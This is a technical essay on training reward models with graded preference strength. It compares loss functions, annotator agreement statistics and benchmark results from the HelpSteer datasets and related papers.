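The scaled loss concentrates on pairs that the model ranks wrongly, while the margin loss keeps widening the score gap in pairs that it already ranks correctly. Consistent with this, *Llama 2* reports that the margin pushed the reward model's scores towards two extreme groups, and that a larger margin made the split more pronounced. Extreme scores need not harm a model that only has to pick the better response, but they matter more when reinforcement learning uses the scores as rewards.

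Under the scaled loss, a wrong grade at the top of the scale does up to three times as much damage as under the plain loss. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues still expect the scaled loss to be more robust to annotation errors overall, because they think most errors occur in pairs with slight preferences, where the weight is lowest. Their argument depends on strong grades being more reliable, so a careless annotator who often chooses "much better" would weaken it.

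### Where the scores settle

The slope shows which way training moves a gap, but not where the gap stops. To find the stopping point, we can consider a reward model that can set each pair's gap to any value without affecting other pairs.

With a soft label, the slope reaches zero when σ(gap) = p. Solving for the gap gives log(p / (1 − p)), with natural logarithms as before. The usual values lead to these gaps:

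| Grade | Soft label | Gap at lowest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 0.95 | 2.94 |
| Better | 0.85 | 1.73 |
| Slightly better | 0.75 | 1.10 |
| Negligibly better | 0.65 | 0.62 |

Evenly spaced labels produce unevenly spaced gaps. The gap grows by only 0.48 from the first grade to the second, but by 1.21 from the third to the fourth. A developer who picks round numbers for the labels is also deciding, perhaps without noticing, how much more a strong preference counts than a weak one. Kim and colleagues' formula makes this choice explicit because the gap settles at γ times the quality difference.

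If everyone chose A, the plain, margin and scaled losses all have no minimum at any finite score gap, whether the grade was 1 or 3. The HelpSteer2-Preference training data fit this case because NVIDIA kept only pairs with a clear overall direction. Strength then affects the scores only because training is finite and all pairs share the same network. When a change to the network would help one pair and hurt another, a pair with a weight of 3 has more influence than a pair with a weight of 1.

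The ordered logit falls between these cases. For any grade below the top one, the loss is lowest in the middle of the grade's band, which for "A better" is a gap of 2 with the thresholds above. The top band has no upper limit, so its loss keeps falling as the gap grows.

When people disagree, scaling the loss by stated strength can change the reward gap that minimizes it. Suppose 70% of people choose A and grade it 2, while 30% choose B and grade it 1. The plain loss is lowest at a gap of log(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.85, where the Bradley–Terry formula gives a 70% chance that someone prefers A. The scaled loss multiplies each side by its average grade, so it is lowest at log((0.7 × 2) / (0.3 × 1)) = log(1.4 / 0.3) = 1.54. This gap corresponds to 82%, which is A's share of all the strength points people gave, although only 70% of them chose A.

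The other methods converge to different values. The figures below use margins equal to the grades, soft labels of 0.85 for grade 2 and 0.75 for grade 1, and the same fixed thresholds as before.

| Loss | Gap at lowest loss | Share preferring A, according to Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.85 | 70% |
| Margin | 2.35 | 91% |
| Scaled | 1.54 | 82% |
| Soft label | 0.71 | 67% |
| Ordered logit | 1.25 | 78% |

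Only the plain loss recovers the true share. The soft label gives too low a share because it allows for disagreement twice. The 30% who chose B already lower the average, and the labels then discount every vote as well: 0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.67. The ordered-logit score has its own formula for the probability of each grade, so the Bradley–Terry share is not really the right way to read it, but the share puts the gaps on a familiar scale.

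A developer may want something other than an estimate of the share, because people can agree completely about differences of very unequal importance, as in the comparison of a spelling correction with dangerous medical advice. A score that counts strength might be a better guide to value, but it may also favour the response that the minority prefers. If 60% slightly prefer A with a grade of 1 and 40% prefer B with a grade of 2, the scaled loss is minimised at a score difference of log(0.6 / 0.8) = −0.29, in favour of B. This is reasonable if the minority really does have twice as much at stake, but a mistake if it just gives higher grades for the same strength of preference.

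### Learned thresholds

With ordinal regression, the developer doesn't have to choose margins, weights or labels, but the thresholds cannot be learned without some further constraint. If a pair graded "A better" has a gap of 2, in the middle of the band from 1.5 to 2.5, the model gives that grade a probability of 24.5%, for a loss of 1.407. Multiplying every score and threshold by 10 makes the gap 20 and the band 15 to 25, which raises the probability to 98.7% and lowers the loss to 0.013. Every pair is still in the same band, so the model has learned nothing new.

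The formula fixes the size of the random error in the annotator's impression. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if the model has placed every training pair in its correct band, multiplying everything else by any number greater than 1 reduces the loss, so no finite solution is best. The error becomes negligible by comparison, as though annotators never wavered between two grades. Pairs in the wrong band would counteract this, because their loss grows roughly in proportion to the scale. But a large network can fit nearly all its training data, especially when each pair has only one label.

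Their remedy is regularisation, which discourages extreme values by adding a penalty to the loss, in this case a constant, λ, times the sum of the squared thresholds. In their runs without it, both thresholds and scores kept growing. With λ = 1, the thresholds settled within the first 100,000 training steps. With λ = 0.1, they also settled, but only after a series of sudden jumps. The scores were unreliable during the jumps, so the researchers did not use model versions saved then.

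Even with the penalty, the score gap for a top-grade pair could in principle grow without limit while the thresholds stayed fixed, because this grade has no upper threshold. In practice, the scores remained stable. The developer still has to choose λ, the penalty's weight. In experiments, values from 0.1 to 5 worked best, depending on the model and dataset. A larger λ pulls the thresholds towards zero, so their values reflect the choice of λ as well as how annotators use the scale.

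The developer must also decide whether to make the thresholds symmetric, so that if "A much better" starts at 2.5, "B much better" starts at −2.5. Making them symmetric assumes that swapping the two responses would reverse the grade without changing its strength. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if annotators behave this way, the thresholds in an ordered logit must be symmetric. For a seven-grade scale, symmetry reduces the thresholds to learn from six to three.

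They suggest that real annotators might grade asymmetrically because people are more cautious about strong praise than strong criticism. This seems unlikely to matter on a comparative scale, because "A much better than B" praises A and criticises B at once. The sign of the grade only shows which response won, and A and B are usually the first and second responses on the screen. A more plausible cause is a preference for one position, such as the slight preference for Response 2 in HelpSteer2-Preference. Separate thresholds could account for this with a lower threshold for "Response 2 slightly better". With symmetric thresholds, the bias would either distort the scores or remain as error.

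Both versions assume that one set of thresholds fits every annotator. If one vendor's annotators say "better" where another's say "slightly better", the shared thresholds will fall somewhere between the two usages. Learning a separate set for each vendor would be a simple extension if the records show which vendor supplied each grade.

### The wisdom-of-the-crowd assumption

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, defend soft labels with an assumption about annotators as a group. They treat each annotator as a random member of a population and give each grade a numerical label between 0 and 1. They assume that, for each pair of responses, the average label over annotators equals the share of the population that prefers A to B, so the label is an unbiased estimate of that share.

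The paper's subtitle, *Wisdom of the Crowd*, refers to a competition that Francis Galton described in 1907, in which 787 people guessed the weight of an ox. Their guesses averaged 1,197 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198. Similarly, no single annotator needs to know how many people prefer A, as long as the annotators' errors cancel out.

Suppose 80% of people prefer A, and annotators can answer "A" (1), "same" (0.5) or "B" (0). The assumption holds if the average label is also 0.8. This happens if 60% of annotators answer "A" and 40% answer "same" (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8), or if 70% answer "A", 20% "same" and 10% "B". Liu and colleagues prove that some pattern of answers satisfies the assumption for any set of labels whose range includes the true share. If the highest label were 0.95, the assumption would fail for a pair where 99% of people prefer A.

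If the assumption holds, graded and two-way labels give the same expected loss for every reward model, so with unlimited data both lead to the same scores. In the example, the gap settles at log(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39, as it would if annotators had only voted for A or B.

The benefit of grades comes with limited data, because graded labels can be less noisy. For a pair with a true share of 80%, the variance of a single label is as follows:

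| Labels available | Least noisy pattern of answers | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 80% answer 1, 20% answer 0 | 0.16 |
| 0, 0.5, 1 | 60% answer 1, 40% answer 0.5 | 0.06 |
| 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 20% answer 1, 80% answer 0.75 | 0.01 |

In this best case, one label on the five-grade scale estimates the share as precisely as 16 two-way votes. The proof relies on converting a graded label into a vote with a weighted coin toss, so that a label of 0.75 becomes a vote for A with probability 0.75. The toss keeps the average the same but adds noise, so the vote cannot be more informative than the label it came from.

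Liu and colleagues state the result in terms of Rademacher complexity, a measure of how easily a class of models can fit random noise. A lower value gives a better guarantee that a model will do nearly as well on new data as on its training data. They prove that complexity is never higher with graded labels than with two-way labels, and never higher with labels giving the exact population share than with graded labels. The theorem does not give the size of the improvement. It also does not guarantee that five grades are better than three, because annotators may not use the extra grades. For example, if 80% of annotators answer 1 and the rest answer 0, a five-grade scale is no better than a simple vote.

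### What the theory implies for ties

Under the assumption, a tie is a label of 0.5 and belongs in the training data like any other. Discarding ties would waste records and, in the example with 60% "A" and 40% "same", leave only votes for A, so the loss would push the gap towards infinity instead of 1.39. Ties alone are not enough, because a model trained only on ties could reach the minimum loss by giving all responses the same score.

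An older approach is to predict ties explicitly. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) shows that the ordered logit with three grades and symmetric thresholds is the same as a tie model Rao and Kupper published in 1967. Liu and colleagues reject this model for reward training because it adds a number to tune and because a reward model doesn't need to predict how often people will call a tie. Afsharrad and colleagues have since weakened the first objection by showing that training can set the thresholds, though they still had to tune the regularisation. The second objection is more persuasive when a developer only wants the scores.

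Labelling ties 0.5 works only if annotators don't also use them to mean "I don't know". In the earlier medicines example, suppose 95% of qualified people would prefer the warning, but most annotators can't judge and mark a tie. The theory has no separate way to represent "I don't know", so their labels would pull the average towards 0.5, as if informed opinion were evenly divided.

### When the assumption fails

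A more basic difficulty is that few annotators receive a definition of strength that refers to other people's preferences. The guidelines that Wang, Bukharin and colleagues used, for example, define the grades by the kind of difference between the two responses. In the earlier example of two responses that differ only in the spelling of "necessary", almost everyone would prefer the correct one, so the true share is close to 100%. But if all annotators follow the guidelines and answer "slightly better", a developer who uses 0.75 for that grade gets an average label of 0.75. Adding annotators would not bring the label closer to the true share, because they would also be correct to answer "slightly better".

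Strong minority views cause a similar error. If 70% of annotators find A slightly better (0.75) and 30% find B much better (0), the average is 0.525. The gap between the two scores settles at 0.10 instead of 0.85, so the responses score almost equally even though a clear majority chose A.

Filtering can break the assumption even when the original answers satisfy it. Suppose three annotators each have a 70% chance of choosing A, and the developer keeps a pair only if all three agree. They all choose A 34.3% of the time and all choose B 2.7% of the time, so A is the preferred response in 93% of the pairs the developer keeps. NVIDIA's filters have a similar effect, and its rule of preferring the shorter response in a tie would also break the assumption.

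Liu and colleagues' experiments could not reveal these problems because the assumption held by construction. The researchers used an existing reward model's scores to calculate a preference probability for each pair, then generated the graded labels from that probability. The results are evidence about what happens if annotators behave as the theory requires, but the experiments did not test whether annotators behave that way.

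Liu and colleagues propose instead to change the instructions so that "slightly better" means that 75% of the population would prefer the response. This gives the label a clear numerical meaning, but it asks annotators to guess what other people would think and changes what the field records. The spelling correction and the correction of a dangerous dose would both get the highest grade, because nearly everyone would prefer the corrected response in each case. A developer would need another question to find out which mistake matters more.

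## How consistently people report preference strength

Every method of training on preference strength assumes that different annotators mean roughly the same thing by "much better", and that the same annotator would give the same grade another day. There is little direct evidence for either assumption, and the highest agreement figures come from data that developers had already filtered for agreement.

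### Weighted kappa

Researchers usually measure agreement on a graded scale with quadratic-weighted kappa. On NVIDIA's scale from −3 to 3, the disagreement between two annotators is the square of the difference between their grades. It is 1 if they answer 2 and 3, 4 if they answer −1 and 1, and 36 if they answer −3 and 3. Kappa compares the average disagreement with what chance would produce if annotators used each grade equally often as before but without regard to the pair in front of them:

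κ = 1 − (average squared difference observed / average squared difference expected by chance)

Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0.

Because the grades carry a sign, kappa measures agreement on direction and strength together, but mostly direction. Suppose two annotators always prefer the same response, with each response winning half the time, but pick the strength (1, 2 or 3) at random. Their average squared difference is 1.33, against 9.33 expected by chance. This gives a kappa of 0.857, which looks like excellent agreement even though the strength grades contain no information.

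### Agreement before and after filtering

Kappa for the raw grades in HelpSteer2-Preference was 0.489, which Wang, Bukharin and colleagues call moderate. They conclude that it is hard to get annotators to agree on both direction and strength. Kappa rose to 0.843 after they limited the spread of the three most similar grades to two points, and to 0.878 after they also dropped pairs that averaged zero.

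The two later figures describe the filtered data, not the annotators. To see how much the filters contribute, imagine that exactly three annotators judge each pair and all of them choose among the six grades at random:

| Stage | Kappa in HelpSteer2-Preference | Kappa with random grades |
|---|---|---|
| Raw grades | 0.489 | 0 |
| After the limit on spread | 0.843 | 0.829 |
| After dropping pairs that average zero | 0.878 | 0.857 |

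After filtering, the random annotators would look almost as reliable as the real ones, but the limit on spread would remove 72% of the random pairs, compared with 10% of the real ones. A developer can fairly say that the remaining labels agree closely. However, a new annotator from the same pool would probably agree with the others about as much as annotators did before filtering.

HelpSteer3-Preference has a kappa of 0.890 after similar filtering, and the same caution applies. Wang, Zeng and colleagues credit strict recruitment, quality control and filtering, but judging how much the first two helped would require the kappa before filtering. They compare 0.890 with the earlier dataset's 0.878, which excludes pairs with an average preference of zero. The new figure includes such pairs, so the closer comparison is the earlier dataset's 0.843, which includes them too.

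Kappa also depends on how widely the grades are spread. In HelpSteer3, it is lower for multilingual pairs (0.857) than for general ones (0.896), even though the multilingual annotators were no further apart in absolute terms. Their grades were closer together overall, which lowered the disagreement expected by chance. The published standard deviations imply that the average squared difference between annotators was about 0.83 for multilingual pairs and 0.87 for general ones.

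In the test by Khorasani and colleagues, the withheld annotator always agreed with the others when their average strength was above 1.5, but the limit on spread also makes any other result impossible. If two annotators answer 2 and a third answers −1, the third is three points away, so the filter removes either that answer or the whole pair. The withheld annotator disagreed in about 118 of the 3,236 cases with lower average strength, and in all of these the other two must have answered "slightly better".

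Agreement is much lower in unfiltered data. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined MultiPref, a dataset in which four annotators graded each pair as a tie or as a slight or significant preference. Kappa was 0.268. For the unfiltered HelpSteer2 ratings, they calculated preference strength by subtracting one response's helpfulness score from the other's, and kappa was 0.389. The 0.489 for direct comparisons is higher, though part of the difference may come from the forced-choice scale, which has no zero and so spreads the grades out.

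In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, annotators strongly preferred opposite responses. Zhang and colleagues read a sample of these disagreements and attributed most of them to differences in taste or to ambiguous prompts. Length was a factor in 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases they examined, and errors in a response were a factor in 24%. A "much better" rating may therefore reflect only an annotator's strong feelings about long answers.

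### The same people three days later

Differences in taste between annotators don't affect a test in which each person judges the same pairs twice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* describes a small test of this kind. Participants compared two answers to a question from their own ChatGPT history, one of which drew on personal details. The scale had five points, with "about the same" in the middle. Three days later, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. The intervals below are 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published counts:

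| First answer | Same side chosen again | Share | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% | 41–74% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% | 60–84% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% | 57–77% |

The difference between slight and strong preferences is 15.3 percentage points, with a standard error of about 11.2, so the 95% interval runs from −7 to 37 points. The result is therefore consistent with a large difference or none. The interval is probably too narrow, because it treats the 75 judgements as independent although they came from only ten people.

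Even if slight preferences do change side more often than strong ones, part of that difference would come from the scale. An annotator who moves one step from "slightly better" can land on "about the same", which the test counts as a change of side, while one who starts at "much better" has to move two steps. Slight preferences would therefore look less stable even if all annotators wavered equally. The published counts don't show how many people switched to preferring the other response.

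The researchers tested their model only on "much better" pairs, which left 291 of the 673 judgements that were not ties. This was cautious, but it discarded 57% of the preferences based on a difference that may not exist. Even in the category they kept, a quarter of the repeated choices had changed within three days.

### A weak preference or none

An unstable slight preference might be real but weak, or the annotator might have no preference and be answering only because the task requires it. The repeat test cannot rule out the second possibility. Participants called 18% of pairs ties in the main data, so a person who answered at random but used ties that often would pick the same side again about 41% of the time, which is right at the bottom of the interval for slight preferences.

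In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) use survey research to distinguish "non-attitudes", which are answers from people who have no opinion, from "constructed preferences", which people put together on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. Constructed preferences can still be useful for training. They accept, for example, that an annotator who would choose A on 75% of occasions has a measurable weak preference.

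In PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot responses, researchers found 44 cases where an annotator's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. They classified 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. One annotator scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

These proportions apply only to cases chosen for their inconsistency, so they don't show how common non-attitudes are. The classification also depends on the researchers' view of which content could give someone a preference. The annotator who scored the greeting may not have known what number an adequate greeting deserves, but might still reliably prefer it to an insult. Ghafouri and colleagues say that comparing two responses can be more direct than answering an abstract question, and that clear differences in quality probably produce stable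 preferences, which leaves slight preferences as the doubtful cases.

Repeating the question gives only limited evidence of whether a slight preference is real. In a forced choice, someone who chooses A 75% of the time will give the same answer twice 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²), compared with 50% for someone who guesses. A study would need about 120 repeated pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, and the test above had 29 slight preferences. Annotators would also match their first answer 62.5% of the time if they had firm preferences in a quarter of the pairs and guessed in the rest. Asking a third time would not distinguish these explanations, since three identical answers would occur in 43.75% of cases under both.

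In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), annotators disagreed mostly about whether a difference was worth reporting, and much less about which response was better. Five annotators judged 120 pairs with a tie option, after the researchers had left out a sixth who agreed less with the others. In 63% of their disagreements, one person called a tie and the other chose a response. When both chose a response, they agreed well, with an average unweighted kappa of 0.68.

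*Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), which compares AI-generated research ideas, found a similar pattern. Human judges avoided choosing opposite sides in 90% of comparisons but gave exactly the same verdict in only 44%. The first figure is high partly because a tie never counts as an opposite choice. Judges who picked at random among A, B and a tie would avoid opposite choices 78% of the time and match exactly 33% of the time.

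These results suggest that the preferences people volunteer are usually real, even if others see no difference. They are less reassuring about forced choice, where people who would have called a tie must choose a side and will presumably pick the lowest grade. "Slightly better" there probably includes both weak preferences and guesses, and nobody has measured the proportions.

### Strength and separate ratings

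If strength grades measure a difference in quality, they should match the difference between separate ratings of the two responses. In HelpSteer2-Preference, strength grades have a correlation of 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness scores. The scores differed by one point in 58.0% of slight preferences and by three or four points in 93.4% of strong preferences.

The correlation is weaker support than it appears because, like kappa, it uses signed numbers. It would be 0.86 even in the earlier example, where annotators agree on direction and choose strength at random. The people who compared the responses had also just rated them, so they may have chosen a grade to fit their scores. A better test would have one group rate the responses and another compare them, and would correlate only the sizes of the differences.

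Even without NVIDIA's tie-break rule, the consistent preferences in 45.5% of equally rated pairs would be hard to interpret, because the researchers kept only the three most similar grades for each pair. If annotators see no difference and answer −1 or 1 at random, three annotators will all agree 25% of the time. With four annotators, the three most similar grades will be identical 62.5% of the time, and with five they always will be. NVIDIA used three to five annotators per pair, so guessing could produce the 45.5% figure. Counting the discarded grades as well would give a fairer test.

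### Different habits with the same scale

Wang, Zeng and colleagues suggest that the distributions from HelpSteer3's vendors, Scale AI and Translated, may differ in shape because annotators were trained differently or because the multilingual prompts were easier. They suspect the multilingual prompts were easier because they came from ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations up to April 2023, when models were weaker and users may have asked for less. The general and science prompts came from WildChat, a later collection.

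Setting the two datasets side by side shows that neither explanation fits neatly:

| Data | Vendor | Prompts | Most common grades | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2-Preference | Scale AI | ShareGPT | Near 0 | 1.72 |
| HelpSteer3, general | Scale AI | WildChat | Near −2 and 2 | 2.04 |
| HelpSteer3, science | Scale AI | WildChat | Near −2 and 2 | 2.06 |
| HelpSteer3, code | Scale AI | ShareGPT | Near −2 and 2 | 1.92 |
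| HelpSteer3, multilingual | Translated | ShareGPT | Near 0 | 1.70 |

If Scale AI's annotators had a fixed habit of giving strong grades, HelpSteer2-Preference should also have two peaks. If ShareGPT prompts produced small differences, the code pairs should have only one peak. Neither prediction holds, but both explanations could still be right with adjustments. Scale AI may have changed its annotator training between projects, and code prompts may be difficult whatever their source.

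NVIDIA could settle the matter by having Translated's annotators rate a few hundred general English pairs and having Scale AI annotators who speak the languages rate a few hundred multilingual pairs. If each group's distribution kept its shape on the new pairs, the cause would be the annotators' habits or training. If each distribution changed to resemble the other group's, the cause would be the prompts and responses.

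Individual annotators also differ in how they report preferences. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgements, some annotators never called a tie between two items, while others did so in up to 25.7% of comparisons. Annotators varied more when they rated items one at a time on a five-point scale. One gave the highest or lowest score 10% of the time, and another 81%. Comparing two items seems to reduce the effect of personal habits but not eliminate it.

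Researchers can estimate such habits if annotators judge some of the same items. *VetScore* (2026), a project on checking answers to veterinary questions, had annotators score how harmful each claim could be. The researchers then fitted a Rasch model, a method from educational testing similar to ordinal regression, which places every claim on a common scale and gives each annotator their own thresholds between scores. The thresholds differed substantially, so the same score from different annotators often meant different levels of harm.

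Ordinal regression with a single set of thresholds can correct only for rating habits that all annotators share. *Beyond Binary Preferences* reports that shifting every training label by one grade barely affected the reward model's accuracy, because the learned thresholds shifted with the labels.

### Comparing strength across people

Kaufmann and colleagues' method can rank each annotator's comparisons separately, from strongest to weakest preference, and train the reward model to reproduce that order. Each annotator needs to use higher grades for stronger preferences, but two annotators can mean different things by "much better". Because the method doesn't rank one annotator's comparisons against another's, it does not capture any real difference between annotators, such as when one of them happened to receive the pairs with the most serious errors.

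Whitfill and Slocum asked five annotators how much they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one, since $5 is five times $1 for everyone. But $5 can matter much more to one person than to another, and nobody in the study actually paid. The researchers therefore divided each annotator's amounts by the standard deviation of those amounts, so a person who answers $1, $2 and $3 ends up with the same values as one who answers $10, $20 and $30.

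After this adjustment, the combined amounts formed a smooth distribution with a single peak, which Whitfill and Slocum take as a sign that differences between annotators caused no serious problem in aggregate. The distribution's shape can't show that the amounts are comparable, because the division always gives every annotator the same spread. The adjustment also assumes that all five annotators saw equally important differences on average. This is reasonable if they received pairs at random, but not if a doctor judged the medical questions and someone else judged the poems.

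A third approach is to ask annotators what other people would prefer. In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) asked three annotators how many people out of ten would prefer each response. Someone who liked A could still answer that only two in ten would choose it. The answers are all in the same unit, and a researcher can check them by polling people, which is impossible for "much better". However, like the wording that Liu and colleagues proposed, the question measures how many people share a preference, not how much the difference matters to them.

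Annotators who use a scale consistently may still be judging different things. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" can mean informative to one person, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. Each could give the same grades every time, so a repeat test would not reveal the difference, and correcting their thresholds would not remove it.

How much this matters depends on what the developer wants strength to measure. When annotators rate how serious a factual error is, they are estimating something outside themselves, and shared pairs with agreed grades can help align their scales. Matters of taste, such as a playful or formal tone, have no agreed grade to use as a reference. Two annotators who both answer "much better" may care to very different degrees, and none of these methods can measure that difference directly.

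## Reward models trained with stated strength

Even if annotators use strength grades inconsistently, the grades might still improve a reward model. Researchers have tested this by training models on the same comparison records with different losses. In the best-matched test that used human grades, using the grades raised accuracy by about one percentage point, and only with one of the two losses tried.

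### What the benchmarks measure

Most of these experiments use RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks that each contain a prompt, a better response and a worse one. A reward model gets a task right if it gives the better response the higher score, so guessing would score 50%. The tasks fall into four categories:

| Category | What the model has to tell apart |
|---|---|
| Chat | A good response from a bad one |
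| Chat-Hard | A great response from a good one |
| Safety | Refusing an unsafe request from complying with it |
| Reasoning | Correct from incorrect answers to maths and coding problems |

RM-Bench covers chat, maths, code and safety. Each comparison pairs a correct response with one that contains subtle errors, and the benchmark varies the style of both. In easy comparisons, the correct response has the more elaborate presentation. In normal ones the styles match, and in hard ones the wrong response is more elaborate. A reward model that mostly rewards elaborate presentation will do well on the easy comparisons and score below 50% on the hard ones.

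Both benchmarks test only which response the reward model scores higher. They don't measure whether it puts a wide gap between safe and dangerous medical advice and a narrow gap between two spellings, although teaching it to do so is the main reason to ask about strength. Strength grades can improve benchmark results only by helping the model rank responses correctly.

### Meta's margin

Meta ran an early test when it developed the margin loss for Llama 2. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) reports that the margin improved the helpfulness reward model's accuracy mainly on pairs whose responses were easy to tell apart. This limits the margin's value, because a reward model usually ranks those pairs well anyway.

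Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because its benefit shrank as the dataset grew. That decline would make sense if strength grades mainly compensate for scarce data. Later experiments with open datasets used far fewer comparisons than Meta had, so strength should be more likely to help in them.

### Three losses on the same pairs

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues ran the most closely matched comparison. They trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a 70-billion-parameter model, on the 6,766 training pairs in HelpSteer2-Preference with the plain, margin and scaled losses. They then repeated the experiment from a different starting point, a model they had already trained to predict the helpfulness rating of a single response. These are the RewardBench scores:

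| Starting point | Loss | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Plain | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 | 91.5 |
| Base model | Margin | 98.0 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 | 91.5 |
| Base model | Scaled | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 | 92.7 |
| Ratings model | Plain | 98.9 | 82.9 | 93.7 | 95.4 | 92.7 |
| Ratings model | Margin | 98.3 | 83.8 | 94.0 | 95.8 | 93.0 |
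| Ratings model | Scaled | 98.0 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 | 93.7 |

The scaled loss beat the plain loss by 1.2 points when training started from the base model and by 1.0 when it started from the ratings model, removing about one error in seven in both cases. The margin loss beat the plain loss by 0.3 points from the ratings model. From the base model the two tied overall, but the margin loss scored 4.1 points higher in Safety and 3.1 lower in Reasoning.

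The ratings model scored 93.0 before it was trained on any comparisons, higher than any model trained on comparisons alone. Of the three losses, only the scaled one improved on that score. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues conclude that ratings and comparisons work about equally well as long as the loss accounts for preference strength, and that the two kinds of data complement each other.

These differences are small for a benchmark of this size. An overall score near 92 has a standard error of about half a point from the limited number of tasks alone. The uncertainty in the difference between two models is harder to calculate because they tend to fail on the same tasks, but a difference of 1.2 points from single runs is weak evidence at most.

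The researchers also used RewardBench to decide which models to report. They tried three learning rates for each loss and saved a version of the model every ten training steps. They then tested the last version and the three with the lowest validation loss, and reported the highest RewardBench score. If they chose the learning rate in the same way, each figure in the table is the best of up to 12 results. The best of 12 independent draws from a normal distribution averages 1.6 standard deviations above the mean, so the scores are probably somewhat too high. This would raise scores more for a loss whose results vary more between versions, which is not necessarily the scaled loss.

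### Filtering mattered about as much

The same team tested how much its filters for disagreement had contributed. Each row below uses the scaled loss and starts from the ratings model:

| Training data | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| All filters | 93.7 |
| Including the 10% of pairs with widely spread grades | 92.7 |
| Also averaging all the grades for a pair, not just the three most similar | 92.3 |

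Removing both filters lowered the score by 1.4 points, slightly more than the scaled loss had gained over the plain one. A developer with several annotators per pair may therefore gain as much from discarding disputed pairs as from using the annotators' grades in the loss. The researchers did not test keeping pairs whose grades average zero.

Another of their checks gives a rough idea of how much scores can vary for unimportant reasons. They found 42 prompts in the dataset that shared at least seven consecutive words with a RewardBench prompt, often just a common opening. Training without them gave a score of 93.3, which the researchers describe as "not very different" from 93.7. Yet they treat the equally large drop from 92.7 to 92.3 as further evidence for filtering.

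They also derived comparisons from the older helpfulness ratings instead of asking annotators to compare responses. A model that started from the ratings model and was trained on these comparisons with the scaled loss scored 92.9, no better than the ratings model alone. The direct comparisons therefore seem to have added information that the ratings lacked, although this test does not separate the effect of the grades from that of the choices.

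### Training a language model directly

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues also used each loss to train a language model directly with DPO. They evaluated the results with three automatic tests in which a version of GPT-4 judges the answers:

| Model | MT-Bench (1–10) | AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) | Arena Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.22 | 38.1 | 55.7 |
| Plain DPO | 8.66 | 40.4 | 52.8 |
| Margin DPO | 8.58 | 41.1 | 52.6 |
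| Scaled DPO | 8.74 | 41.0 | 52.9 |

The results hardly support the researchers' claim that the scaled version performed best, which they say underlines the importance of modelling strength. The three versions are within 0.7 points of each other on AlpacaEval, where each score has a standard error of about 1.7, and within 0.3 on Arena Hard, where the 95% intervals extend almost 3 points either way. On Arena Hard, all three also scored lower than the model they started from. The gap is clearer on MT-Bench, but the researchers used that test to choose which saved versions to report.

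Reinforcement learning produced a much better model, which scored 85.0 on Arena Hard. Its rewards came from a reward model trained with the scaled loss. The researchers did not repeat the run with a reward model trained with the plain loss, so it is unclear whether preference strength contributed to the result.

### Ordinal regression against the older losses

*Beyond Binary Preferences* covers more models and losses. Afsharrad and colleagues trained three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. The table gives the RewardBench score, then the RM-Bench score. The last column shows the ordered logit with symmetric thresholds, their main version of ordinal regression.

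| Dataset and base model | Margin | Scaled | Soft label | Ordered logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, Llama | 80.2 / 65.7 | 75.7 / 62.1 | 72.2 / 58.8 | 84.3 / 65.1 |
| HelpSteer2, Mistral | 74.9 / 60.7 | 80.0 / 63.0 | 69.4 / 53.5 | 77.9 / 64.7 |
| HelpSteer2, Zephyr | 76.8 / 62.5 | 78.1 / 60.5 | 80.7 / 62.7 | 76.8 / 63.7 |
| HelpSteer3, Llama | 77.1 / 65.0 | 78.1 / 67.3 | 80.5 / 67.1 | 80.7 / 67.6 |
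| HelpSteer3, Mistral | 72.7 / 62.0 | 75.6 / 58.4 | 69.9 / 58.3 | 74.9 / 60.1 |
| HelpSteer3, Zephyr | 70.7 / 60.9 | 73.0 / 60.7 | 70.0 / 58.7 | 76.4 / 61.5 |
| Average | 75.4 / 62.8 | 76.8 / 62.0 | 73.8 / 59.9 | 78.5 / 63.8 |

The ordered logit beat all three older losses in seven of the twelve settings, but at least one older loss did better in each of the other five. The ordered logit's average lead over each older loss is about 2 to 4 points across both benchmarks, roughly as the researchers say. Its average lead over the best older loss in each setting is only 0.2 points. That comparison is harsh, because a developer cannot know in advance which older loss will do best. The ordered logit was rarely far behind the best older loss, which is the strongest argument for using it.

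Afsharrad and colleagues found that the margin loss beat the scaled loss in five of the twelve settings, whereas Wang, Bukharin and colleagues at NVIDIA had found the scaled loss ahead from both starting points. The disagreement depends on the benchmark, since the scaled loss won five of six comparisons on RewardBench, which the NVIDIA team had used, while the margin loss won four of six on RM-Bench. Afsharrad and colleagues also trained much smaller models for eight passes over the data, while the NVIDIA team stopped after one because its models overfitted beyond that.

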